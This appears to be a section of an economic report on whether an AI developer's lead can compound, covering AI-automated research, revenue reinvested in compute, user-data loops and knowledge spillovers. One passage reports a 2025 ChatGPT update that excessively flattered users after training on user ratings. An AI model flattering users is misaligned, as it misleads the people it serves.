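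He later withdrew this last step in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He wrote that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If every developer hoards its ideas, the leader's advantage in ideas grows but its lead in time stays the same. He compared this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them increases as they accelerate, but they remain three seconds apart.

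Shared ideas weaken the lead further. Kokotajlo imagined a leader that makes 10% of its new discoveries itself and takes the rest from public research. Because rivals can use the same research, the leader's lead in ideas grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

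Even after his correction, Kokotajlo thought that one company would probably have a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also still believed that a shorter lead is enough to gain one when technology moves faster.

Another objection was that a developer that hoards its technology gives up income it needs for compute, so rivals that sell theirs could outspend it. Kokotajlo replied that investors or a rich parent company could fund a project for years, and that a government could fund one with taxes. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a company can sell access to its technology without revealing how it works. This reduces the conflict between income and secrecy, although customers can still use the product in their own research.

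A commenter on the review asked whether a decisive lead might depend on the gap in ideas rather than the lag in time. If so, the correction would weaken the original argument less, because the gap can grow while the lag stays constant. Kokotajlo agreed that this might be a better model. He suggested checking historically whether the number of years needed for a decisive lead has fallen in step with the rise in new ideas per year.

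### How much research AI systems do now

Most figures on AI's role in AI research come from AI developers. Chan and colleagues cite two that Anthropic reported about itself. AI systems' share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development that AI systems carried out by themselves, with only broad human supervision, rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Chan's co-authors include Anthropic and OpenAI staff.

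Neither percentage measures how much faster research has become. If AI systems did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research that needed all its tasks in fixed proportions would be about 1.35 times as fast. The real speed-up could be larger because AI systems also help with the remaining 74%. It could be smaller if the automated tasks were the easy ones, or if staff spent much of the saved time checking results.

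Cunningham and colleagues estimate more directly how much AI raises the productivity of AI research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. They find that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has actually raised it by about 9% since the launch of coding agents. If these gains compounded, ten points would make research about 2.4 times as productive at 9% and about four times as productive at 15%. They conclude that feedback is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, although it appears to be strengthening.

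The authors call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the 9% relies on reported gains among AI engineers, which can be too optimistic. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, cites a study in which AI tools slowed some software developers down. But a successful machine learning researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks, AI models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours.

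Direct tests have also had mixed results. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from a few seconds in 2023. One automated pipeline produced a research idea, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a machine learning workshop. But OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some debugging problems from the company's own research that experienced staff could solve. Tentative extrapolations suggest that AI systems could automate projects lasting months by mid-2028. Toner and colleagues note that OpenAI aims to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

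Success at AI research may not carry over to other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising training code, from broad ones that make a system useful in the economy. If better algorithms mainly improved the narrow ones, a leader's research could accelerate while its advantage in other fields grew slowly. Chan and colleagues see a similar divide in training data. An AI system can quickly test its own changes to code, but learning in fields such as biology may require slow and expensive experiments.

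Better information would narrow the range of plausible outcomes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) observes that current benchmarks mainly test software engineering and largely omit how researchers generate and choose ideas. It proposes tracking, among other things, how companies divide compute and spending and how researchers use their time. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI systems produce. Participants in Toner's workshop reached no consensus on whether progress was more likely to accelerate or level off, and the workshop warned that new data might not settle the question because the two camps make different assumptions about how research works.

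### Do rivals gain the same speed-up?

When developers sell their coding agents, rivals can use them too. In Kokotajlo's analogy, these products are part of the wind that pushes both cars. If the leader and follower gain equally from the agents, the lag between them shortens.

The leader has some advantages in using its own models. It can start earlier, because companies often use new models for research before releasing them. Its staff know the models' strengths and weaknesses, and the company can adapt the models to its own work. Toner and colleagues describe an employee of a frontier company who used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand training environments, far more than he could have built himself.

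The leader may also be able to run more copies of its AI researchers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes the gains from AI-assisted research as perhaps noticeable but "not game-changing" in April 2026, and predicts that this will change within a few years. Developers with more compute could then run more AI researchers than their rivals, and the capability gap could widen even if the compute gap stayed the same.

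In Gan's calibrated model, research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, so a developer with ten times as much compute as another would advance about 3.2 times as fast at the same capability and date. If the leader had this advantage over the follower at every level of capability, and nothing spread between them, the lag would grow by about two thirds of a month each month. To keep the lag constant, the follower would need to get about two thirds of its progress from diffusion.

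## Revenue reinvested in computing power

A leader with more compute can advance faster, but it has to pay for chips and data centres. A better model can attract customers and investors, whose money pays for the next model's compute. This loop could widen a lead even if AI systems did none of the research. Sytsma's simulations include a similar loop through income and hardware.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and spend

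OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic are good tests of the loop because AI models are almost their whole business. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, in the prospectus for its initial public offering of shares (IPO). US rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus, but Anthropic's 2026 figures are unaudited. OpenAI is still private, but its audited 2025 accounts leaked. Most of its 2026 figures come from journalists who saw investor documents or spoke to unnamed people.

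| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $13.1 billion (leaked accounts) |
| Operating loss, 2025 | $8.1 billion | $20.9 billion (leaked accounts) |
| Revenue, July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion (unaudited) | $10 billion (unnamed source) |
| Operating loss, July–September 2026 | $0.6 billion (unaudited) | $10.9 billion (investor documents) |
| Annualised revenue | $81 billion on 31 October (unaudited) | $50 billion at the end of November (unnamed sources) |
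| Cash and similar assets, end of September | $131.8 billion (unaudited) | over $130 billion (company statement) |
| Future spending commitments, mostly for compute | $895 billion | about $750 billion |

The Anthropic figures are in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). OpenAI's 2025 accounts are in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Its later figures are in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

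Anthropic's revenue includes everything that customers pay for its models through cloud companies, while OpenAI's includes only its share of some such sales, according to the Russian news report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). This accounting difference does not explain the whole revenue gap. Anthropic's sales, marketing and partnership costs, which include the cloud companies' fees, were about 20% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Taking 20% off its third-quarter revenue would leave $13.6 billion, still well above OpenAI's $10 billion.

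Annualised revenue, or the revenue run rate, is a looser measure. A company takes its revenue over a recent period, which can be a single day, and extends it to 12 months (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). Such figures can be badly wrong. In September, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, cited unnamed sources for a figure of nearly $70 billion, but in October OpenAI put it at only about $50 billion.

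### Who pays for the compute

Dividing revenue by total operating costs gives a rough idea of how much customers pay for and how much investors have to cover:

| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 11% | not available |
| 2025 | 36% | 38% |
| July–September 2026 | 97% | 48% |

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each relied on investors for more than 60% of their operating costs. Customers now cover almost all of Anthropic's costs and about half of OpenAI's. OpenAI's figure would be about 43% if its costs included the shares it paid staff, which were worth $2.6 billion according to *WSJ*, Kommersant's summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

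Compute is Anthropic's largest cost. The company spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in early 2025, but only 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, according to Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*. Over the first half of 2026, it took in $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $8.95 billion on compute.

Customers are therefore paying for the compute that Anthropic already uses, but investors are paying for most of its expansion. Its operations generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, while financing brought in $110.8 billion, about 28 times as much. In November, it sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising another $79.4 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). It must pay $69.8 billion of its commitments within 12 months, so it will need both continued revenue and the money it has raised.

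Lenders also help pay for computing power. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) describes deals in which a separate company borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees the debt. The first deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom has announced another worth $63 billion.

No comparable breakdown of OpenAI's compute is public. Close to half of the company's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. That is more than OpenAI's revenue for the year, although some of the money may have paid for things other than compute. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026. Your AI Reference (2026), a secondary source, puts OpenAI's March funding round at $122 billion. More recently, OpenAI has struggled to complete a $20 billion round, even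 after lowering its target valuation.

### From a better model to more income

A leader's sales can surge or stall within weeks, depending on the quality of its latest model. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September 2026, then stalled in October and November. People familiar with the matter blamed the slowdown largely on the poor reception of its next model, GPT-6.2.

Price competition reduces what a lead is worth. OpenAI has cut prices to win business customers from Anthropic, and its GPT-6.1 Terra model costs half as much as two others in its range, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). If Anthropic has to match such cuts, the same technical lead will earn it less money to spend on compute.

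Many users also pay nothing for the compute they use. About 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, only 8.5% of its weekly users. The rest bring in little except advertising revenue, which recently reached $3 billion a year. A popular model can therefore raise costs faster than income.

Some of a leader's income goes to its rivals. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all took a fee and also build or sell competing models. Anthropic has also committed at least $114.5 billion to Google for computing power through 2033. That money helps fund a competitor's data centres, though Google must use some of the capacity to serve Anthropic.

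### From income to compute

Developers cannot quickly turn revenue into computing power. Anthropic expects to spend a further $125 billion to $150 billion on Google-designed chips for delivery between 2028 and 2031. By the end of June, it had also signed $321 billion of leases that had not yet begun. These delays protect a leader that ordered early, because a rival cannot catch up immediately by raising money.

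Commitments to buy computing power also force the leader to bet on future demand. Many of Anthropic's contracts require payment whether or not it uses the capacity. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company could go bankrupt if it planned for revenue to grow tenfold in a year and revenue grew only fivefold. Anthropic also warned investors that its suppliers might deliver capacity late or not at all if financing became scarce.

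A developer without enough chips to serve its customers can also rent a competitor's spare capacity, so an early lead in building data centres does not guarantee a lasting lead in using them. *Anthropic's S-1*, a reconstruction of the company's finances by the investment platform Augment, cites a report that Anthropic was renting compute from its rival xAI for $1.25 billion a month.

The loop matters less when a rival can draw on income from another business. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft together plan capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The quarterly figures below are from the Financial Times, as reported in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Free cash flow is the cash a business has left after capital spending.

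| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Capital spending, July–September | Free cash flow, July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $75.8 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | over $50 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $35 billion | −$2.1 billion |

These totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and much of the AI spending serves other companies. Even so, Alphabet can pay for its own AI research out of advertising income, and a state can pay for its own out of taxes, whether or not their models are ahead.

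Even these companies can run short of cash. A year earlier, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together had a positive free cash flow of $36.4 billion in the same quarter. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that capital spending by the largest cloud companies could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, leaving them $163 billion short. Money also cannot always speed up construction. Microsoft cut its spending plan for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late.

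### From compute to a better model

Each improvement in a model takes more compute than the last. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that ten times as much training compute lowered a model's prediction error by only about 11%. The extra compute can still be worth paying for, because a small reduction in error can make a model useful for many more tasks.

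Developers also differ in how well they use compute. Epoch AI notes that the best models are not always the ones with the most training compute, and thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 are probably inefficient for their size. But it doubts that greater efficiency could make up for having a tenth of the total compute.

### A two-firm example

Suppose a leader earns $40 billion a year and a follower $20 billion. Each spends half its revenue on compute, and their combined revenue doubles every year. Their shares of next year's revenue depend on how much compute each buys this year.

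Let *q* be the leader's compute divided by the follower's, which is 2 at the start. Next year's revenue ratio is *q* raised to the power *e*, where *e* measures the strength of the whole loop. If *e* is 1, the leader always earns twice as much as the follower. The table shows revenue with a weaker and a stronger loop:

| Year | Leader, *e* = 0.5 | Follower, *e* = 0.5 | Leader, *e* = 1.2 | Follower, *e* = 1.2 |
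|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40 billion | $20 billion | $40 billion | $20 billion |
| 1 | $70 billion | $50 billion | $84 billion | $36 billion |
| 2 | $130 billion | $110 billion | $175 billion | $65 billion |
| 3 | $250 billion | $230 billion | $369 billion | $111 billion |

With the weaker loop, the follower almost catches up within three years, although the leader spends more on compute every year. With the stronger loop, the leader's revenue grows from 2 to 3.3 times the follower's. Spending the income from a better model on more compute therefore makes the lead compound only if each advantage in compute produces a proportionally larger advantage in revenue.

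A leader that reinvests a larger share of its revenue than the follower can keep its lead even when the loop is weak. If the leader spent 60% of its revenue on compute and the follower 40%, and *e* were 0.5, the leader's revenue would settle at 1.5 times the follower's.

Outside funding can overturn the result. In year 1 of the stronger loop, the leader spends $41.8 billion on compute and the follower $18.2 billion. If investors gave the follower the missing $23.6 billion, or 65% of its revenue that year, both would have the same compute and earn the same revenue in year 2. By comparison, Anthropic's financing in the first half of 2026 was nearly seven times its revenue. But if investors also gave the leader money in proportion to its revenue, the follower would gain no ground.

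Nobody has measured *e* for AI companies. If capability rises with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model of research speed, revenue must rise faster than the square of capability for *e* to exceed 1. That is possible if most customers choose the best model even when its advantage is small, but less likely if they choose by price or use several models.

### How OpenAI lost its lead in revenue

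In 2025, OpenAI's revenue was 2.8 times Anthropic's, and it spent 2.7 times as much. But in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion, compared with about $6.7 billion for OpenAI. If reinvesting revenue in computing power strongly reinforced a lead, OpenAI's lead should have widened.

Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $1 billion at the end of 2024, $9 billion a year later and $47 billion in late May 2026, according to InterCapital, an investment firm. Reuters, citing one unnamed source, reported more than $65 billion by the end of July, and Anthropic's filing gives $81 billion for the end of October. Much of the growth came from Claude Code, a tool that helps software developers write and edit programs.

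OpenAI's existing customers gave it little protection because the market was growing so fast. Anthropic could overtake it mainly by winning new business, even as OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Investors also let Anthropic spend far more than it earned. Amazon and Google, which compete with both companies, were among Anthropic's largest backers.

In this episode, a larger income did not secure a lead between two companies that could both build frontier models. It is weaker evidence that a distant follower could catch up, because Anthropic already had strong models and access to billions of dollars. It also does not show that OpenAI lost a lead in capability, since Anthropic may have chosen a better market or built a better product around a similar model.

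Anthropic's own lead might last longer. Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue both grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter, so Anthropic still earned about 1.7 times as much. Its annualised revenue then rose by $10 billion in October, while OpenAI's was roughly the same at the end of November as two months earlier. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an investment analysis, estimates that half of a lead on benchmarks disappears within 6 to 12 months, but forecasts that the cost of switching suppliers will last longer. Businesses that have built Claude into their work might therefore stay after a rival releases a better model. Slower market growth would test this forecast better, because rivals would have to win more of each other's customers.

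### When leaders invest more than followers

If investors are willing to fund both the leader and the follower, the outcome depends on which has more to gain from investing. Economists have studied this question since the 1980s and found that either can have the stronger incentive.

Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) modelled two firms that compete for an advantage over many years. They found that the gap between the firms tends to move in whichever direction increases their combined profits, although other effects can outweigh this one. Suppose two evenly matched AI developers would undercut each other and earn $10 billion each, while a clear leader would earn $50 billion and its follower nothing. Staying ahead is then worth $40 billion to the leader and drawing level is worth only $10 billion to the follower, so the leader has more reason to invest and tends to pull away.

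The result reverses if evenly matched developers can both earn good profits. If each made $30 billion by serving different customers, catching up would be worth $30 billion to the follower, while staying ahead would be worth only $20 billion to the leader.

AI companies may be moving closer to the first case. Anthropic has long relied on businesses and OpenAI on consumers, but OpenAI's president now says most of the company's revenue comes from businesses (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). If the two compete for the same customers, they have more reason to cut prices, and each has more to gain from a clear lead.

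Athey and Schmutzler (2001) identified another reason for a leader to invest more. An improvement is worth more to a company with more sales. Suppose a $5 billion training run would raise revenue by 10% for one year. At third-quarter sales rates, Anthropic would gain $6.8 billion, more than the cost of the run, while OpenAI would gain only $4 billion. This advantage fits AI well because a developer pays for training once and can then sell the model to any number of customers. It weakens if the leader's research is less productive than the follower's, for example because the leader has already made the easiest improvements or the follower can copy them.

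Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) explained why close rivals may invest the most. In their model, firms improve their technology one step at a time. Two evenly matched firms that compete fiercely earn little, so each has a strong reason to get one step ahead. A firm that is behind has less reason to invest, because catching up would only return it to fierce competition. In the researchers' data on British companies, innovation rose with competition at first, then fell as competition became very intense.

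The huge losses that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted in 2025 are consistent with close rivals trying to pull ahead of each other. In the economic model, however, a rival can automatically copy the leader's previous technology, so it never falls more than one step behind, and the leader stops investing once it is one step ahead. AI developers can get several steps ahead, and they have to keep investing because a rival may release a better AI model within months.

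Followers can also have the stronger incentive to innovate. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that an established firm may invest less than a challenger in a major innovation when success is uncertain, because the new product would partly replace profits the established firm already earns. Josh Lerner later found that firms just behind the leader in the disk drive industry innovated more than the leader. A new AI model also takes sales from its developer's older ones, but this matters less while the market is growing quickly.

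A follower that is too far behind may give up. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) showed that even a small head start can end a race if the follower has no way to jump ahead, since it knows the leader can always match its efforts. A follower that might overtake the leader through a breakthrough has a reason to continue. AI developers sometimes make such breakthroughs, and a follower with a rich parent company or state support can afford to wait for one.

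## User data and experience from deployment

Besides bringing in revenue, customers who use a model show its developer which tasks they want done, which answers they accept and where the model fails. If the developer uses this information to improve the model, it may attract more users, who supply more information. Sytsma's simulations include such a loop, but it rarely produced a very large income gap by itself.

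Like the revenue loop, the user-data loop widens a lead only if it gives the leader a larger relative advantage than the leader already has. For example, a leader with twice as much data as the follower would have to attract more than twice as many users.

### Learning from one user and from all users

In *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, Hagiu and Wright (2020) distinguish two forms of learning from customers. Google Maps learns across users, because data from every driver improve the traffic predictions that all drivers see. Google's Nest thermostat learns within one user's account, adapting to the habits of a single household.

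AI assistants can learn across users, as when a developer trains its next model on many people's conversations. They can also learn about a single user by remembering that person's projects and preferences, which makes the assistant more useful to that person but not to anyone else. This kind of memory therefore does little to widen a lead in capability. It mainly protects the leader's revenue by making customers less willing to leave.

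For an individual, this switching cost may be small. If an assistant's memory is worth $5 a month to its user, and a rival, learning at a steady rate, would take four months to catch up, switching costs the user about $10. A free month of a $20 subscription would more than cover that. The user may also be able to copy some of the stored information to the rival. A business faces higher costs if it has written instructions for one model, linked the model to its databases and trained its staff to use it.

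Hagiu and Wright show that the two kinds of learning can reinforce each other even when both products are free. Users who know that leaving will become harder want the product they expect others to choose, because other people's data will improve it. If everyone expects the leader to stay popular, that helps keep it popular. But in *Data-enabled learning*, a later article on policy, Hagiu and Wright think such effects are usually weaker than ordinary network effects, such as those of a telephone network, and less likely to lock customers in.

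### When an advantage in data lasts

In Hagiu and Wright's model, two firms compete on price for the same customers in every period. The value of a firm's product is *s* + *f*(*N*), where *s* is its quality without user data, *N* is the number of periods the firm has already served the customers, and *f*(*N*) is the value of what it has learned from them. Learning can stop after a certain number of periods.

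A firm may sell below cost to gain data that will earn it money later. The winner therefore depends on what each firm could still learn, as well as on what it already knows. Let *A* be the average value of a firm's learning over all future periods if it won every one of them:

A = (1 − δ) × [f(N) + δ f(N + 1) + δ² f(N + 2) + …]

Here *δ* is the weight firms give to the next period relative to the present one. The follower wins if its advantage in *s* is at least as large as the leader's advantage in *A*.

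In the table's example, each period of learning adds one point and *δ* is 0.9. The leader has served customers for five periods and the follower for none, so the leader's data currently make its product five points better.

| Learning stops after | Advantage in *s* that the follower needs |
|---|---|
| 5 periods | 1.3 points |
| 10 periods | 2.8 points |
| Never | 5.0 points |

If learning stops after five periods, a follower whose product is otherwise 1.4 points better can win despite its five-point disadvantage in data. The follower will eventually learn everything the leader knows, so it can afford to subsidise customers until then. The leader's data protect it much better when learning never stops. They also protect it better when firms care less about the future. At a *δ* of 0.5, the figure in the first row rises from 1.3 to 4.0.

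A follower can also win if it learns more from the same amount of data. If a firm starts learning only after it has collected some minimum amount, the leader's extra data may be worth little until the leader reaches that minimum.

In the basic model, the firm that wins one period wins every later one, because its advantage in learning keeps growing. This result depends on *s* staying the same, but AI developers release new models every few months, and a better training method can raise a follower's *s* by more than the leader's data are worth. In the model, a follower can also sell at a loss for as long as that is worthwhile, but real investors may not allow this.

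### How much data improve search results

Researchers have studied this loop longest in web search, where Google has about 90% of the world market. Google and Microsoft, which owns the rival search engine Bing, both have a commercial interest in how the value of data is judged. Google argues that additional data soon stops helping, while Microsoft has told the European Commission that the need for data is a significant barrier to new competitors.

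A search engine learns from clicks. If most people who type a query skip the first result and choose the third, the engine can move the third result up. Researchers often measure quality by the click-through rate, which is the share of searches in which the user clicks on a result, or on the top result in particular.

Popular queries have much higher click-through rates than rare ones, partly because they are easier to answer. *Scale Effects in Web Search*, by He, Kannan and colleagues, reduced the effect of this difference by following about 18,000 fairly new queries on two search engines. As each query collected its first 1,000 or so clicks, its click-through rate rose by about two percentage points, from around 70%. Learning then appeared to slow. The researchers, most of whom worked at Microsoft, said a gain of this size could still matter. If a new search engine could reach 60% without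 user data, two or three points would be 20–30% of its gap with an established rival at about 70%.

*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that separated the effect of user data from that of the algorithm. Cliqz, a small German search engine, answered 5,000 queries using 12 different amounts of its user data, from 0.1% to 100%, with the same algorithm. People then rated a sample of the results without knowing which search engine had produced them.

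For the most popular 5% of queries, quality stopped improving once Cliqz used about 20% of its data, and its results were about as good as Google's. For the other 95%, which made up 74% of searches, quality was much lower and was still rising when Cliqz used all its data. People made each of these rarer queries only about once a week on average. The experiment could not show whether more data would have let Cliqz match Google's quality on them. Cliqz closed soon afterwards.

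In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) estimated that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. Bing is a much larger search engine than Cliqz. They tracked nearly 44,000 new queries on Bing for a year and found that each doubling of data improved results by a similar amount. Their fitted curve implies that doubling Bing's data would raise its click-through rate by about 0.6 percentage points, while cutting the data to a tenth would lower it by about 1.8.

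The researchers call this part of their work speculative because it rests on strong assumptions, but it is compatible with the Cliqz result. Bing already has enough data to answer many queries that Cliqz saw too rarely, so it has less to gain from more data. A data advantage may therefore protect a leader better against a small newcomer than against a large rival.

A follower can also replace some of the leader's data with its own. *Trade-offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2024) reports a 108-day experiment with more than 2.3 million users at a Chinese company that used a leading search engine's suggestions to help complete its users' queries. The company withheld those suggestions from a random group. In that group, clicks on the company's own suggestions fell by 8–9% in the first three weeks, but by only about 4% in the last few. The loss shrank as the company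 collected more data of its own, which suggests that relying on the leader had slowed its learning.

### Do better results attract more users?

Even a clear improvement in quality brings in more user data only if users respond to it. Allcott and colleagues tested this with 2,354 people in the United States, using a browser extension to record their searches. When they asked Google users to choose a search engine and helped them set it up, only 1.2% switched to Bing. They estimated the cost of switching at less than one cent per fortnight.

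Many people had never tried the alternative. The researchers offered some Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% accepted. A third of those who switched chose to stay with Bing when the payments ended. Inattention also kept people from switching. The researchers estimated that 34% of users would never switch for this reason, even if they preferred the other search engine.

Quality had a much weaker effect. The extension reversed the order of Bing's results for some of the people using it. They rated Bing lower, but its market share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, a change too small to distinguish from chance in this sample. The true fall could have been as large as nine points.

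From these estimates, the researchers calculated that learning from data would amplify other changes in market share by only about 1%. If a new policy moved 100 people from Google to Bing, the added data would improve Bing's results enough to attract about one more. Giving Bing all of Google's click data would leave Google's market share at 88.9%. Even if users responded to quality as strongly as the experiment allowed, the effects of data would be small compared with those of inattention and inexperience.

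Other economists expect data to matter more. Klein and colleagues cite a 2021 model by Prüfer and Schottmüller in which user data make innovation cheaper. A leader can then copy a smaller rival's improvement at lower cost and regain its lead. The rival expects this, so it does not invest. Data could therefore protect a leader that is no longer improving its product much.

A European Union decision will test these views. From January 2027, Google must share anonymised search data with eligible competitors (Pala, 2026, *EU orders Google to open Android AI features, share search data*). AI chatbots that search the web can qualify, but they may not use the data to train general AI models (Search Engine Journal, *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*). Google will suppress some rare queries to protect privacy, but its attempt to remove more than 90% of unique queries failed (Rijo,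 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*). Rare queries matter because they showed the largest benefits in the Cliqz experiment.

### What developers learn from use of their models

A search engine can store the best result for a query and show it to the next person, but a language model has to produce a new answer each time, so its developer needs lessons that carry over to other requests. The developer can get several kinds of evidence from how people use the model.

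Preference ratings are the most direct form of user feedback. A user rates an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or chooses between two answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of what people prefer. But people sometimes prefer answers that are bad for them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI later said that it had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened another signal that kept flattery in check.

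The same episode shows how deployment exposes failures. OpenAI's tests before release had not stopped the update, but users noticed the problem within days and posted examples online, where competitors could learn from them.

Coding tools give their makers evidence that depends less on opinion, such as whether a program runs, whether it passes its tests and whether the programmer keeps the change. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported in September 2025 that it was updating its autocomplete model several times a day based on which suggestions users accepted. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

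This is good evidence that usage data can quickly improve a product, although Cursor was reporting on itself. It is weaker evidence that such data creates a lasting lead. Cursor's autocomplete handled more than 400 million requests a day, and the results do not show how much worse a company with a tenth of that traffic would have done. Predicting a programmer's next edit is also a narrow task, so the gains might not carry over to a general model.

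### Limits on a leader's use of its data

Developers cannot train on everything their customers do. OpenAI and Anthropic say they do not train models on business customers' data by default. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking consumer users whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. The most valuable customers may therefore contribute the least training data. Developers can still learn from these customers' complaints and from their own staff's use of the model.

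Some of the data also go to other companies. When a programmer uses a frontier model through an independent code editor, the editor's maker can see which changes the programmer keeps and use that information to train its own model, as Cursor did.

Followers can create substitutes for user data. They can pay people to rate answers, or have a model attempt thousands of programming problems and keep the solutions that pass automatic tests. Such synthetic data help the leader too, but in Hagiu and Wright's model they can still reduce its advantage. In the earlier example where learning stops after ten periods, giving both firms the equivalent of three more periods of data cuts the advantage the follower needs from 2.8 points to 2.0. The follower gains more because the leader has less left to learn.

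People who use several models further reduce the leader's data advantage, because they bring the same kinds of task to each developer. As in web search, the leader's advantage is likely to be greatest for rare tasks. For example, a leader might have 100 million sessions and a follower 10 million. If one session in 100,000 involves a certain problem, the leader sees it 1,000 times and the follower 100 times, which may be enough for the follower to find a solution. If only one session in 10 million involves it, the leader sees it ten times and the follower perhaps once.

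### Whether the loop can widen a lead

If returns to data for language models resemble those in web search, a larger user base gives the leader a roughly constant advantage. Suppose each doubling of data adds one point of quality, and the leader has four times as much data as its follower. The leader then gets a two-point lead from its data. If both developers double their data every year, that lead stays at two points, and it grows to three only when the leader has eight times as much data as the follower. If both models improve by 12 points a year from all causes, a two-point lead puts the follower two months behind.

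The leader would have to keep increasing its share of all user data to widen the gap. That may be difficult, since OpenAI lost its lead in revenue to Anthropic despite ChatGPT's huge number of users. This is only indirect evidence about learning from data, and Anthropic may have had more of the data that mattered for coding. If so, the loop could have helped Anthropic overtake OpenAI.

User data seem more likely to slow the loss of a lead than to widen the lead. They could matter more in work where developers cannot check results automatically and mistakes take months to appear, such as managing a long construction project. A follower could not easily generate data on such work itself, and might need its own customers to learn from. But a leader that keeps its best model private gives up most of this advantage, because it learns only from its own staff and a few partners.

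## Ideas that spread between developers

A follower with less compute, income and user data than the leader can still use the leader's ideas. Economists call this a knowledge spillover, because one firm pays for research and other firms benefit from it. The diffusion in Sytsma's and Gan's models includes spillovers.

### How knowledge leaves a leader

| Route | What the follower gets | How soon | What it must still do alone |
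|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and technical reports | Methods, results and sometimes code | On publication, which may come long after the discovery | Work out missing details, gather data and train a model |
| Staff who change employer | Practical knowledge, including what failed | When the person starts work | Supply compute and colleagues, and adapt the methods to its own systems |
| Informal talk | Hints about which approaches look promising | Within days, sometimes before a release | Check the hint and develop the method |
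| Study of a released product | Proof that something is possible, with clues from its speed, price and behaviour | On the day of release | Find a method that gives the same result |
| Theft | Documents, code or finished weights | At once | Run the stolen model on its own chips and learn to build the next one |

Staff can pass on what papers leave out, and only a few people may know the most valuable parts. OpenAI lists 21 "foundational contributors" to the research behind o1, its first reasoning model, so a rival might learn a lot from a handful of recruits. Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), an interview with OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, describes constant recruiting raids on his 500-person lab.

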